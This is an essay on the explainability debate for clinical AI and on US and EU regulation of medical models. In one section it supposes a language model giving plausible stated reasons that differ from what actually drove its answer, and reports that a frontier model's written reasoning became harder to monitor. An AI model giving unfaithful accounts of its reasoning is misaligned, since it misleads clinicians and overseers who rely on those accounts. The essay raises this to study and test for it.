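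Subgroup results can show doctors problems only in the groups that testers thought to define, and even a large study can contain too few examples of a rare problem, as KataGo's record did. For instance, if a software update made a scanner's images slightly sharper, analyzing older images by age or race would not reveal how the change affected a model's scores.

The FDA requires Clairity to monitor its product after sale, and the company's plan covers changes to compatible scanners and shifts in each site's statistics. This monitoring can detect some errors quickly. If a clinic's average score rises from 2 to 3 per cent in the month after a scanner upgrade, the women's real risk is unlikely to have changed so fast, and the company can investigate. An error that gives high scores to the wrong women but leaves the average the same is much harder to notice.

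Only later diagnoses can reveal that kind of error, and they can take years. The Clairity study avoided the wait by using mammograms whose outcomes doctors already knew, so its images were at least several years old. Of those images, 29 per cent came from the older scanner model. A hospital that starts using a five-year risk model in October 2026 will not have complete results for its first patients until October 2031. By then the hospital may have replaced its scanners, and the developer may have replaced the model.

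## Whether a medical model should have to explain itself

When a model predicts a patient's five-year cancer risk from a mammogram, the doctor usually gets a number without an explanation. Some researchers think doctors should not act on such a number, while others think good evidence of its accuracy is enough. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 publications from six years of this dispute and found neither a consensus nor a trend towards one.

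Luciano Floridi and the philosopher Alex John London repeatedly represented the opposing sides. Floridi proposed that medical AI needs a fifth ethical principle, explicability, alongside the traditional four of respecting autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm and being just. London argued in 2019 that accuracy matters more than explanation.

### Accuracy before explanation

London's argument has three premises and a conclusion:

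1. Medicine often relies on treatments whose mechanism nobody understands. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and researchers still cannot say why lithium stabilises mood.
2. Where knowledge of causes is this incomplete, the results of careful trials are more reliable than the theories that people offer to explain them.
3. Choosing a less accurate model because it is easier to understand exposes patients to missed diagnoses and unnecessary tests.
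4. Therefore, nobody should demand explanations at the expense of accuracy in such a field. Regulators should instead restrict each model to the tasks in which tests have shown it to be accurate.

One of London's examples for the second premise is radical mastectomy. Surgeons long preferred this operation because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return. Trials eventually showed that the theory was false, so an explanation everyone understood had supported a harmful practice.

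Blackman and Veerapen quote critics of the third premise, who object that a more accurate model doesn't necessarily make patients healthier, because doctors respond differently to software than to their own judgement. London can accept this, since he also wants trials that compare a model with standard care and measure the effect on patients, as the Swedish mammography trial did.

A harder problem is that outcomes can hide a model's mistakes. *The Three Ghosts of Medical AI* (Quinn, Jacobs and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that wrongly predicts that treatment would be futile. Doctors withhold the treatment, the patient dies, and the hospital's records count the prediction as correct. The paper also cites an algorithm that used past healthcare costs as a stand-in for medical need. It underestimated the needs of Black patients because the health system had spent less on them. Since its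 labels record costs, a model like this could pass every test against them and still underestimate need.

Neither case shows that a model must explain each output. Anyone who knew that the labels recorded costs could have suspected the second problem without seeing an explanation. But both cases show that validation is only as reliable as the outcome it uses, and that testers need some patients whose treatment did not depend on the prediction.

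In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue that a doctor could be right to believe an algorithm's result without understanding how it was produced. Under their view, called computational reliabilism, people have good reason to trust an algorithm's results if there is evidence that it is reliable, and this evidence can come from outside the algorithm. Similarly, a nurse can reasonably believe a digital thermometer without knowing how its sensor works. But Durán and Jongsma say that a justified belief is not enough to justify an action. A doctor may have excellent reason to believe that a tumour is malignant and still have to decide with the patient whether to operate.

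According to Durán and Jongsma's *Response to our reviewers*, their commentators' most prominent concern was the merits of reliabilism. One difficulty is that an algorithm is reliable only for certain cases. For example, Clairity Breast's highest scores were too high for women in whom radiologists had found nothing suspicious. A doctor treating such a woman therefore needs evidence about patients like her, which an overall reliability figure does not provide.

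### How far the comparison with drugs holds

Aspirin and lithium show that doctors can prescribe a drug responsibly without knowing how it works. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) adds that many doctors don't know the details of a drug's trials either. These doctors trust the drug because the FDA approved it and other experts have examined and used it.

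Chan (2023), in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, replies that although nobody understands how lithium produces its effect, a doctor who prescribes it still knows why this patient is getting it. The patient has an unstable mood, and the drug helped people in trials, whose age and sex the doctor can look up. A doctor who follows a black-box model's recommendation may not know which facts about the patient led to it, because nobody understands how the model gets from the patient's details to the recommendation.

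Blackman and Veerapen answer that a doctor can compare the patient with the people in the model's training data, as with the participants in a trial. This is a reasonable check, but it covers only characteristics that somebody recorded. The pneumonia models that could recognise a hospital by a metal token on the X-ray would have passed it, because a table of patients' ages and sexes would not include the token.

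Drugs and software also differ in how well their results transfer. One author in the review notes that researchers often expect a drug's effect in a trial to carry over to ordinary care, whereas a model can fail at another hospital in the same city. A lithium tablet contains the same compound in every hospital, but a model's output depends on the camera, the lighting and how staff record information, and the developer may soon release a new version. A model for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during development, but poor lighting at a hospital in Thailand made many of the photographs unusable.

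The contrast is large enough that a single successful trial provides less evidence about a model than about a drug. But it isn't absolute, because drugs also affect patients differently, and London observes that people in clinics often differ from those in trials.

The weakness in the comparison with drugs is a better argument for testing a model in each hospital, and again after each update, than for requiring it to explain itself. Blackman and Veerapen point out that an explainable model may transfer just as badly as an opaque one, and that a sensible-looking explanation can accompany a wrong answer. In Thailand, an explanation would not have fixed the poor lighting.

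### Models that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin rejects both unexplained black boxes and explanations that a second method adds afterwards. In 2019 she argued that such an explanation cannot match the original model in every case. If it did, people could use the explanation and discard the model. Since the explanation must sometimes be wrong, she recommends that high-stakes decisions use models that people can understand from the start.

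Such a model might be a short list of rules or a weighted sum. In an invented example, a pneumonia score gives 3 points for low blood oxygen, 2 for fever and 1 for being over 65. A doctor can see how each fact contributed and what would change the result. Babic and colleagues call these models interpretable, and use "explainable" only for black boxes with a separate explanation attached.

The usual objection to readable models is that they are less accurate. Rudin denies that this is always so, and Blackman and Veerapen quote a supporting argument that many powerful models score well because they overfit, meaning that they fit quirks of the test datasets researchers share. Babic and colleagues agree with Rudin about predictions from a few meaningful facts in a medical record, but not about images and genetic sequences, where a readable model may have to leave out too much.

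IDx-DR, which screens retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease, is a compromise between explainable and opaque image models. It looks for named lesions, such as small haemorrhages, that specialists already use to diagnose the disease. A specialist can check the photograph for these lesions without knowing how the software detected them. This design works only if experts have already identified the signs of the disease. Nobody has a list of lesions for a mammogram that looks normal, and named retinal features predicted sex much less well than a full network trained on other photographs.

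The best-known argument for readable models comes from a system that estimated the risk of death from pneumonia. The system rated patients with asthma as low risk because hospitals treated them so intensively that they survived more often than others. Using the score to decide whom to send home would have endangered these patients. The researchers preferred a less accurate model in which they could see and correct the weight for asthma.

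London replies that the prediction was right for patients receiving standard care, and that the mistake would be to use it to decide who needs care. That is true, but as Quinn and colleagues argue, a visible weight gives someone a chance to notice the mistake. They are most likely to notice it when the weight contradicts something doctors already know. An equally misleading weight might look sensible if the condition's risks were unfamiliar.

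### Whether explanations match the model

In a typical post hoc method, according to Babic and colleagues, developers train a second, simpler model to reproduce the black box's outputs and present that model as the explanation. Training it doesn't require the patients' true diagnoses, because it only has to imitate the black box.

A simple rule that closely imitates a black box on average can still fail seriously. In a hypothetical example, a black box flags 100 of 1,000 patients, and the rule gives the same result for 950 of the 1,000. All 50 mismatches could be patients whom the black box flagged and the rule did not, so the rule would miss half of the flagged patients. Even a rule that never flagged anybody would match the black box for 900 patients.

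Other methods explain one output at a time. Hatherley and colleagues describe one called Shapley additive explanations, or SHAP, which divides the difference between a patient's prediction and a baseline among the patient's features. Suppose a model gives everyone a 10 per cent risk of pneumonia, except that people with both fever and low oxygen get 30 per cent. For a patient with both, compared with someone who has neither, SHAP credits each feature with half of the extra 20 points. This split is arithmetically fair, but it doesn't show what the model would predict if one feature were absent. A doctor might conclude that the estimate would be 20 per cent without the fever, when it would be 10 per cent.

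Babic and colleagues call the result of such methods "ersatz understanding", because people feel they understand the model when they have only seen a plausible rationalisation. They add that changing a few pixels can produce a very different explanation for nearly the same image. They also doubt that explanations help investigators after a mistake, since an approximation can mislead them about the real cause. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, warn that such failures cause problems in decisions about individual patients. They would rather rely on rigorous internal and external validation than make explanations a condition of clinical use.

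Durán and Jongsma object to explanations on more general grounds. They ask why people who cannot trust a black box because it is opaque should trust the algorithm that explains it, which may be just as opaque. But if reliability can justify trust in an opaque diagnosis, as their own theory holds, it can also justify trust in an opaque explanation. Researchers then have to test whether the explanations are reliable.

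One such test, by Julius Adebayo and colleagues in 2018, replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers and makes the heat map again. The random network has learned nothing, so if the original map showed what the trained network had learned, the new one should look very different. With some methods, the map barely changed. A method that mainly traces the edges of objects would behave like this, because the edges are in the image regardless of the weights. On a chest X-ray, such a method could produce a convincing map by highlighting the outline of the lungs, even if the network could not detect disease. Other methods passed the test, but a map that changes with the weights may still misrepresent what the network uses.

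Adebayo and colleagues found that post hoc explanations may fail to reveal a shortcut that nobody suspects. This weakens one of the main reasons for wanting them in medicine, which is to catch such shortcuts. A reader can easily interpret a heat map centred on a metal token, but has nothing specific to notice when the signal is spread across the whole image, as it is for race in X-rays.

Hatherley and colleagues defend post hoc explanations as useful even when they do not match how a model reached its output. They argue that people often give reasons that do not match the process behind their decisions, and that doctors rely on colleagues' explanations anyway. Scientists also learn from idealised models that are literally false. Hatherley and colleagues therefore judge an explanation by whether it helps people do something. They cite an experiment by Xinru Wang and Ming Yin in which explanations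 made people better at predicting how a model's output would change with its input.

This defence counters the complaint that approximations are worthless, but not the complaint about single decisions, because an explanation could improve predictions across many cases and still mislead a doctor about a particular patient. Experiments with clinicians are needed to find out whether such explanations do more good than harm.

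### What clinicians do with explanations

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a bad model. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each saw descriptions and chest X-rays of real patients with acute respiratory failure, and judged how likely it was that the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

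The participants assessed two patients without a model and six with one. A standard model made the predictions for three of the six, and a model that the researchers had deliberately biased made them for the other three. A random half of the participants also saw a heat map with each prediction.

| Model | Heat map | Change in accuracy from 73.0% | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | +2.9 points | +0.5 to +5.2 |
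| Standard | Yes | +4.4 points | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased | No | −11.3 points | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased | Yes | −9.1 points | −13.2 to −4.9 |

With the biased model, heat maps improved accuracy by 2.3 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The study therefore found no reliable protection, but it cannot rule out a moderate benefit. An improvement of 7.2 points would have removed nearly two-thirds of the average harm.

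In this experiment, one biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The researchers had trained it to recognise age, and its heat maps highlighted bones, whose density falls as people get older. Clinicians could see that the model was using something outside the lungs, yet some still followed it and diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it. This is a different problem from the one that worries Babic and colleagues, which is that explanations misrepresent the model.

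Explanations worked better in a 2024 study by Julian Senoner and colleagues, which Hatherley and colleagues cite as their main evidence. Radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with heat maps than with the black box alone. They more often followed correct predictions and overruled wrong ones. The results may differ because a radiologist can look at the spot a heat map marks and see whether it is a lesion, while a hospital doctor who sees highlighted bones has to work out what they imply about the diagnosis. The two studies also differed in their participants, models and tasks, so this is a guess.

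More recent evidence from brain scans is less encouraging. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review from 2026, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 scans without help, then with a model's predictions, and then with heat maps as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent with the predictions. Adding the heat maps raised it to 88.5 per cent, which was not a statistically significant further increase. Practice could also account for some of the improvement, since the surgeons completed the three conditions in sequence.

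The same review rated only eight studies (15.7 per cent) as having a low risk of bias. In one of them, researchers randomly assigned 118 people who were not medical experts to three types of explanation. The participants preferred and best understood counterfactual explanations, which show how an image would have to differ for the model to change its answer. Another study surveyed 97 clinicians, who rated heat maps highly for clarity and trustworthiness. Such ratings are weak evidence of usefulness, because Malin Eiband and colleagues found that even explanations giving no real reason can produce similar levels of trust to real ones.

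Many experiments cannot tell better judgement from greater obedience. Suppose clinicians choose between two diagnoses, and a share q of the model's advice is correct. If an explanation raises the rate at which they follow correct advice by a, and the rate at which they follow wrong advice by b, then

change in accuracy = q × a − (1 − q) × b

If a model is right 90 per cent of the time, an explanation that makes clinicians 5 percentage points more likely to follow its advice, whether right or wrong, would raise their accuracy by 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 5 = 4 points. They would be no better at spotting the model's errors, and the same explanation would lower their accuracy if the model were usually wrong. An explanation helps clinicians tell good advice from bad only if it increases how often they follow good advice by more than it increases how often they follow bad advice.

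*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) reports that explanations improved accuracy, but it tested only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. It therefore measured whether explanations help people accept correct advice, not whether they help people reject wrong advice. The paper acknowledges that explanations could have a different effect when the advice is wrong. Senoner's study is better evidence, because radiologists who saw explanations overruled more of the AI's wrong predictions.

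Another way to separate these effects is to give clinicians false explanations. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) did this with a model that recommends insulin doses. The researchers shuffled the features and their supposed contributions, and experts checked that the result made no medical sense. Clinicians then set doses in ten cases without knowing that the explanations were faulty. If false explanations improve decisions or confidence as much as real ones, clinicians are not using the content of the explanations. Ten cases are too few to settle the question, but larger trials could include the same comparison.

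Explanations can also do harm. Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge studies in which explanations increased automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's answer instead of looking for other evidence, or left people performing worse than with no explanation. They suggest making clinicians record their own judgement before they see the model's, or wait 30 seconds. *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer*, a 2026 review, concludes that explanations may raise, lower or not affect clinicians' trust, depending on how people present and interpret them. The evidence does not support a general rule that explanations make a model safer, which is a reason to test each explanation with its intended users.

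### When a model gives its reasons in words

A language model can justify a diagnosis in fluent sentences, which most doctors would find easier to use than a heat map. But even a good medical reason may not be what led the model to its answer. A model could recommend the right scan because of a phrase in the referral letter, then give a textbook reason unrelated to that phrase.

Researchers can test whether a model's stated reasons include everything that affected its answer by changing one fact at a time. Suppose they give a model the same description of chest pain twice, once for a man and once for a woman. If it recommends a heart test for the man and rest for the woman, and mentions only the type of pain both times, its stated reasons have left out something that affected the answer. They would need to repeat each version many times, because a language model can answer the same question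 differently by chance. They would also need to change the facts the model mentions, to check whether those affect the answer.

The experiments in which Google's Gemma model described newly trained words were a test of this general type. Some descriptions reproduced most of a word's effect and others much less, and a reader couldn't tell them apart from the wording. The experiments dealt with simple features of writing, so they don't show how accurate a model's reasons for a diagnosis would be.

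Some language models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to look for mistakes or bad behaviour. OpenAI said in September 2026 that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its most capable released model, had become harder to monitor. So a hospital should not assume that a newer model will show more clearly how it reaches its answers.

Hatherley and colleagues point out that people rationalise too, but they also give an example of the harm when a stated reason isn't the real one. A manager turns down a proposal, citing a lack of money, but actually fears losing influence. The lack of money may be real and a good reason to refuse, but raising the money won't change the decision. A doctor who relied on a model's stated reason could make the same mistake by ordering a test to rule out something that never affected the recommendation.

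### Who needs which explanation

Patients have the strongest claim to an explanation, but technical methods help them least. Chan argues that a doctor who can explain a serious diagnosis may help a patient accept it, and that patients who get answers to their questions are more likely to continue a treatment. One patient may want to know how long a treatment is likely to extend life, and another whether it will cause pain, confusion or sexual problems. A heat map contains no answer to these questions. Ploug and Holm (2025), in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, likewise argue that current concepts of explainability cannot accommodate patients' interests.

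Some of what patients need to know concerns the model's design. Quinn and colleagues imagine a model that ranks treatments by length of life and so recommends chemotherapy to a patient who would prefer a shorter life with fewer side effects. The doctor could discuss this openly if the developer had stated what the model was designed to maximise. Blackman and Veerapen compare unexplained outputs with idiopathic diseases, which have no known cause. Doctors already have to discuss such diagnoses with patients and ask for their consent to treatment.

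Clinicians have to decide whether to accept one output for one patient. Chan would let them use a black box as a "co-pilot" whose suggestions they can confirm themselves. Otherwise, he would allow it only for patients so desperately ill that they have little to lose. This rule would allow software that marks a suspicious area on a mammogram. It would exclude a five-year risk score for a healthy woman, because no doctor can confirm the forecast, even though that is where a model could add most to what doctors already know. Chan accepts this drawback. Someone who gives more weight to London's argument would use the score if trials showed that it helped women.

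Babic and colleagues suggest letting clinicians change a model's inputs and see how the output changes. A doctor could, for example, enter a different age or add a test result. This avoids the problem of an unfaithful explanation, because the doctor sees the model's own outputs. It works well for a handful of facts in a record, but changing a mammogram realistically is much harder.

A hospital needs to know whether the model works on its own patients and when staff should not use it. Hatherley and colleagues recommend combining post hoc explanations with "institutional explanations", a term from Mark Theunissen and Jacob Browning. Institutional explanations describe who built the system, how the developers tried to avoid bias and how they worked with the clinicians who would use it. The hospital can add information about training data, reliability and known failures, and no one has to understand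 the network's computation to provide or use any of this.

For some decisions, though, a hospital should be able to state the rule the model follows. Babic and colleagues give the example of a model that decides which patients with kidney damage get one of a limited number of dialysis machines. A patient who is refused has a claim to know the criteria and to see that they apply equally to everyone. To keep the procedure fair, Babic and colleagues would accept a less accurate model that people can read, but for software that detects abnormal heart rhythms, they prioritize accuracy.

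Developers can make the best use of an imperfect explanation because they can test what it suggests before anyone relies on it. Babic and colleagues criticize post hoc methods but accept them for generating hypotheses. The study of men's and women's retinas used them this way, and later tests did not confirm most of the differences that the network's pictures suggested. A clinician with one patient and one heat map has no second set of photographs to check what the heat map suggests.

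## What American and European rules ask of medical models

In the United States, some medical software is exempt from device regulation if clinicians can review the basis of its recommendations for themselves. In the European Union, makers will have to enable clinicians to interpret and overrule a medical model's output. Neither American nor European law requires anyone to understand how the model computes that output.

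Suppose a company trains a network to estimate a patient's risk of heart failure within five years. The network uses 400 items from the medical record, including diagnoses, prescriptions and the latest result of each blood test. It performs well in tests at several hospitals, but nobody can explain how it combines the items. The model would have to meet different requirements in the United States and Europe.

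### When software escapes device regulation

In 2016 Congress added section 520(o)(1)(E) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. This section excludes software from the legal definition of a medical device if it meets four criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from an instrument such as a heart monitor.
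2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a healthcare professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software*, a guidance document issued on 29 January 2026, gives the agency's current interpretation. It isn't binding, and developers can show in other ways that they meet the criteria.

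Under the first criterion, any diagnostic software that analyses X-rays, retinal photographs or mammograms is a device, even if a clinician can easily follow it. The same applies to software that analyses genetic sequences, which the FDA counts as patterns. The independent-review test therefore matters mainly for software, such as the heart-failure model, that works from information people have already recorded.

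In one FDA example, software uses a woman's family history, earlier mammogram results and BRCA1 status to suggest that her doctor consider more frequent screening. This software can be exempt from device regulation if the doctor can review the basis for the suggestion. Clairity Breast cannot be exempt because it analyses the mammogram image itself.

The third kind, another of the FDA's examples, uses the radiologist's report and the rest of the medical record to suggest follow-up options. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites and supplies a summary of its performance. The FDA still considers it a device, for three reasons:

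- The clinician cannot tell which information it takes from the record or the report.
- The clinician lacks details of the development and validation data, such as whether they were independent and how the cases were spread across sites, breast densities and ethnic groups.
- The clinician cannot find out which key variables influenced the recommendation.

### What a clinician has to be able to review

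To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language the intended users and patients, the inputs, the general method, the data used to develop it and the results of validation studies. The software should also point out missing or unexpected data for each patient. A developer can do all this for an opaque network, and the FDA lists machine learning among the methods a developer might describe.

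The key variables are harder to supply. Suppose the heart-failure model gives a 61-year-old woman a risk of 12 per cent. The company can list all 400 items and describe its tests, which would answer the FDA's first two objections to the mammogram example. But it doesn't know which items raised her risk. The FDA considered the three faults together, so it left open whether the third would be enough by itself. It also says that seeing clearly how the software applied its logic to the patient helps a clinician understand the basis for a recommendation. A company that sold the model without FDA review would take a considerable legal risk.

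The company might add a post hoc method such as SHAP to list the five items that contributed most, but the guidance does not settle whether such a list would be enough. The clinician would be reviewing an approximation of the basis for the recommendation, and as the earlier example of fever and low oxygen showed, SHAP's figures can mislead a doctor about what would happen if one of the listed items changed.

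A model that relies on newly discovered signals may also fail to qualify for the exemption, because the second criterion requires accepted medical sources to support the relevance of the patient information it uses. If the network relied on how often a patient rearranged appointments, the FDA could object even if the company disclosed this clearly. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules for software that predicts cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, provided that it meets the other criteria. But the FDA would regulate the software if it also used genetic variants with no established relevance.

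### Urgent decisions and the 2026 revision

The FDA also considers how much time a clinician has to review a recommendation, because automation bias increases in urgent situations, when clinicians have less time to consider other information. Software that predicts a cardiovascular event within the next 24 hours therefore remains a device, although software that predicts long-term risk from the same facts may not.

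The agency made its main changes on 6 January 2026, when it replaced its 2022 guidance, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). The revision removed most of the wording under which urgent use automatically failed the third criterion, and made urgency part of the independent-review test. The National Law Review pointed out that one passage still contained the old rule and suggested that this was an oversight. On 29 January, the agency deleted a reference to time-critical decisions to make the text consistent.

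Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) report in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that FDA commissioner Marty Makary wanted the revision to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". They call it unusual for the agency to make changes this large without seeking public comment.

An older objection is that the FDA regulates more decision software than Congress allowed. FAH (2020), a federation of American hospitals, criticised a draft that would have covered software that "drives" or "guides" clinical decisions, arguing that such software still only supports the decision when a person makes it. This is a reasonable reading of the third criterion, but human involvement does not satisfy the whole section on its own, because Congress separately required that the professional be able to review the basis for the recommendation.

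### Review as a device

The company could still sell the heart-failure model even though it fails the independent-review test, but would normally first need to show the FDA that the model is safe and effective for its intended use. The agency could authorise it on evidence of performance without an account of how the network reaches each estimate, as it did for Clairity Breast. This is close to London's proposal that regulators limit a model to the tasks in which tests have shown it to be accurate.

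The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on the life cycle of AI devices recommends that a company describe in its submission how it collected and divided its data, how it trained and validated the model, and how it plans to monitor performance after sale.

A company can also ask the FDA to authorise a plan for some future changes in advance. Under guidance from December 2024, the plan should contain the intended changes, the method for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The heart-failure company could plan to retrain its network every year and release each new version only if its AUC and calibration stayed within agreed limits at every test hospital. It would not need a new submission for each update that followed the plan. Extending the model to heart scans would probably fall outside the plan.

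In June 2024 the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published transparency principles for medical devices that use machine learning. Under these principles, developers should communicate a device's intended use, development, performance and, when available, its logic. The 'when available' qualification allows for useful devices whose logic no one can explain.

### When European duties begin

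The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its main duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as some decisions about public services, and from 2 August 2028 to products covered by existing safety laws, including medical devices.

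The heart-failure model would almost certainly be high-risk under the EU's AI Act. The Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs assessment by an independent organisation, called a notified body. EU device law normally requires this assessment for software that informs diagnosis or treatment.

If the company starts selling the model in the EU before 2 August 2028, it can keep selling the same design after that date without meeting the new duties. A significant change to the design ends this exemption, which could discourage the company from making improvements that count as significant changes. Makers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Device law applies throughout.

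The notified body that checks the model under device law will also check it against the AI Act, so the company will not need two separate assessments. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify which AI Act duties can be reduced because another product law already provides equal or better protection.

Some people in the industry wanted device law to take precedence. According to the *AI Digital Health Newsletter* of the trade body MedTech Europe, the Omnibus moved machinery to a system based mainly on machinery safety law, while medical technologies remain subject to parallel requirements. A separate proposal by the European Commission (2025) would revise device law and amend the AI Act's list of product laws. The proposal would make device law the primary framework, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*.

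### What the company has to provide

Article 13 of the AI Act requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's purpose, accuracy, foreseeable risks and human oversight measures, and, where appropriate, its performance for specific groups. The heart-failure model's instructions might state that the AUC is 0.78 overall but 0.66 in people over 80, and that the tests included nobody on dialysis.

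The article also requires information that helps explain the output, but only "where applicable". A company with no reliable way to explain individual estimates could argue that this requirement does not apply. It would still have to show that clinicians can interpret the estimates. If the model is well calibrated, they may be able to do so without knowing why a particular patient's risk is 12 per cent.

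The company may know little about part of the model. If it fine-tuned another firm's foundation model, Article 25 requires the two firms to agree in writing on the information and technical access the company needs to comply. This rule exempts suppliers of free, open-source components, except for general-purpose AI models. A developer who downloads an open image network might therefore have no right to ask its makers about the photographs used in pretraining. Even a written agreement need not give the company access to all the pretraining data.

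Hospitals and developers may also need sensitive data to find errors that affect particular groups. For example, they cannot compare a model's errors by ethnicity if nobody has recorded patients' ethnicity. The Omnibus allows them to use such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, with safeguards such as access controls and later deletion. This permission does not require hospitals to look for bias.

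The table compares the main duties for the heart-failure model. The European column assumes that the company first sells it after 2 August 2028.

| Question | United States, as a device | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| What must the company document? | Evidence that the model is safe and effective for its intended use, and how the company controls quality | The same kind of evidence under device law, plus how it managed data, AI risks, accuracy and record keeping |
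| What must it tell the hospital? | Intended use, directions and warnings | Also accuracy, known limits and how staff should oversee the model |
| What must a clinician be able to do? | Use the model as labelled, with no general right to see its reasoning | Understand its limits, interpret its output, and disregard or override it |
| What happens after sale? | The company reports deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, and hospitals report deaths and serious injuries | The company monitors performance and reports serious incidents, and the hospital monitors use and tells the company about risks |

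### When a patient can demand an explanation

According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that significantly affect them and are based on high-risk systems listed in Annex III. The hospital or company using the system must explain what part the system played and the main elements of the decision. Most medical devices are high-risk under a different annex, so a patient assessed by the heart-failure model would not normally have this right. Annex III does include systems for emergency triage and for pricing health insurance.

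The EU AI Act's right to an explanation formally began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. It may have little practical effect until December 2027, when the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk start to apply.

Patients may have a stronger right under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions made solely by automated means that significantly affect them. AlgoSoc explains that the AI Act's right to an explanation applies only where these GDPR provisions don't already give a person one.

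The EU's Court of Justice interpreted the GDPR right in case C-203/22, decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result from her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that it might be sufficient to tell her how far the result would have changed if her personal data had been different. If the company claimed that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to give the disputed information to the authority or court, which would decide how much she could see.

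A decision is not solely automated if a doctor makes it after considering the heart-failure score along with other evidence. But suppose a clinic's computer refuses a heart scan to everyone who scores below 5 per cent. A patient could ask for an explanation, and the clinic could rerun the model with different facts about her. It might find that a systolic blood pressure of 150 instead of 130 would have raised her score above the threshold.

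The clinic can provide this comparison even if nobody understands the network. The patient learns what would have changed the decision, but not whether the threshold or the model's use of blood pressure is medically sound. She might also wrongly conclude that lowering her blood pressure by 20 points would reduce her real risk as much as it reduces her score.

### What a clinician can override

Patients usually depend on their doctor to notice when a model is wrong. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand its capacities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or override its output and stop the system.

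A clinician may have the power to override a model without being able to judge when to do so. Suppose a hospital uses the heart-failure model to choose patients for a scan, and the model makes the right choice for 900 of 1,000 patients. A clinician who cannot tell right choices from wrong ones overrides 100 of them at random. On average, she reverses 90 right choices and 10 wrong ones, leaving 820 patients with the right choice. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, overriding helps only when more than 50% of the choices she reverses are wrong, compared with 10% of the model's choices overall.

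A doctor can judge when to doubt a model's estimate better than chance if she has information the model lacks. She may know that her patient yesterday started a chemotherapy drug that can damage the heart, that the record contains another person's blood test, or that the company tested the model on nobody with this patient's condition. The information the FDA requests about missing and unexpected data can also help her decide when to doubt an estimate. She can use all of this without following the network's calculation.

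A clinician is unlikely to notice an error caused by a hidden feature of ordinary-looking data. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) quotes the EU AI Act's aim for human oversight, which is to reduce risks, particularly those that persist despite the Act's other requirements. Those requirements include rules on data, accuracy and robustness. The Act therefore relies on clinicians partly to catch errors that developers' tests have missed, although these may be the hardest errors for a clinician to see. In the American experiment with deliberately biased models, clinicians became less accurate even when heat maps showed that a model was using the wrong part of the X-ray.

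*Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the law for making providers responsible for users' awareness without adequately addressing design and working conditions, which also cause automation bias. It adds that the duty is hard to enforce. A company can add a warning to its instructions, but a clinician with two minutes per patient may still accept every score. The hospital decides how much time she has. Article 26 requires it to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but doesn't specify how much time they need.

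The Omnibus also changed the Act's rule on training staff to understand AI. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a specific level. A hospital could therefore hold a course for its clinicians without testing whether they can recognise when the heart-failure model is unreliable.

Hospitals may be able to oversee a model better than individual doctors, because they can see many outcomes. A doctor cannot tell whether 12 per cent was the right estimate for one patient, even after five years. A hospital that compares predicted and actual rates for thousands of patients can detect poor calibration and stop using the model. The hospital would need staff to collect the results and someone with the authority to act on them.

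### What public records disclose

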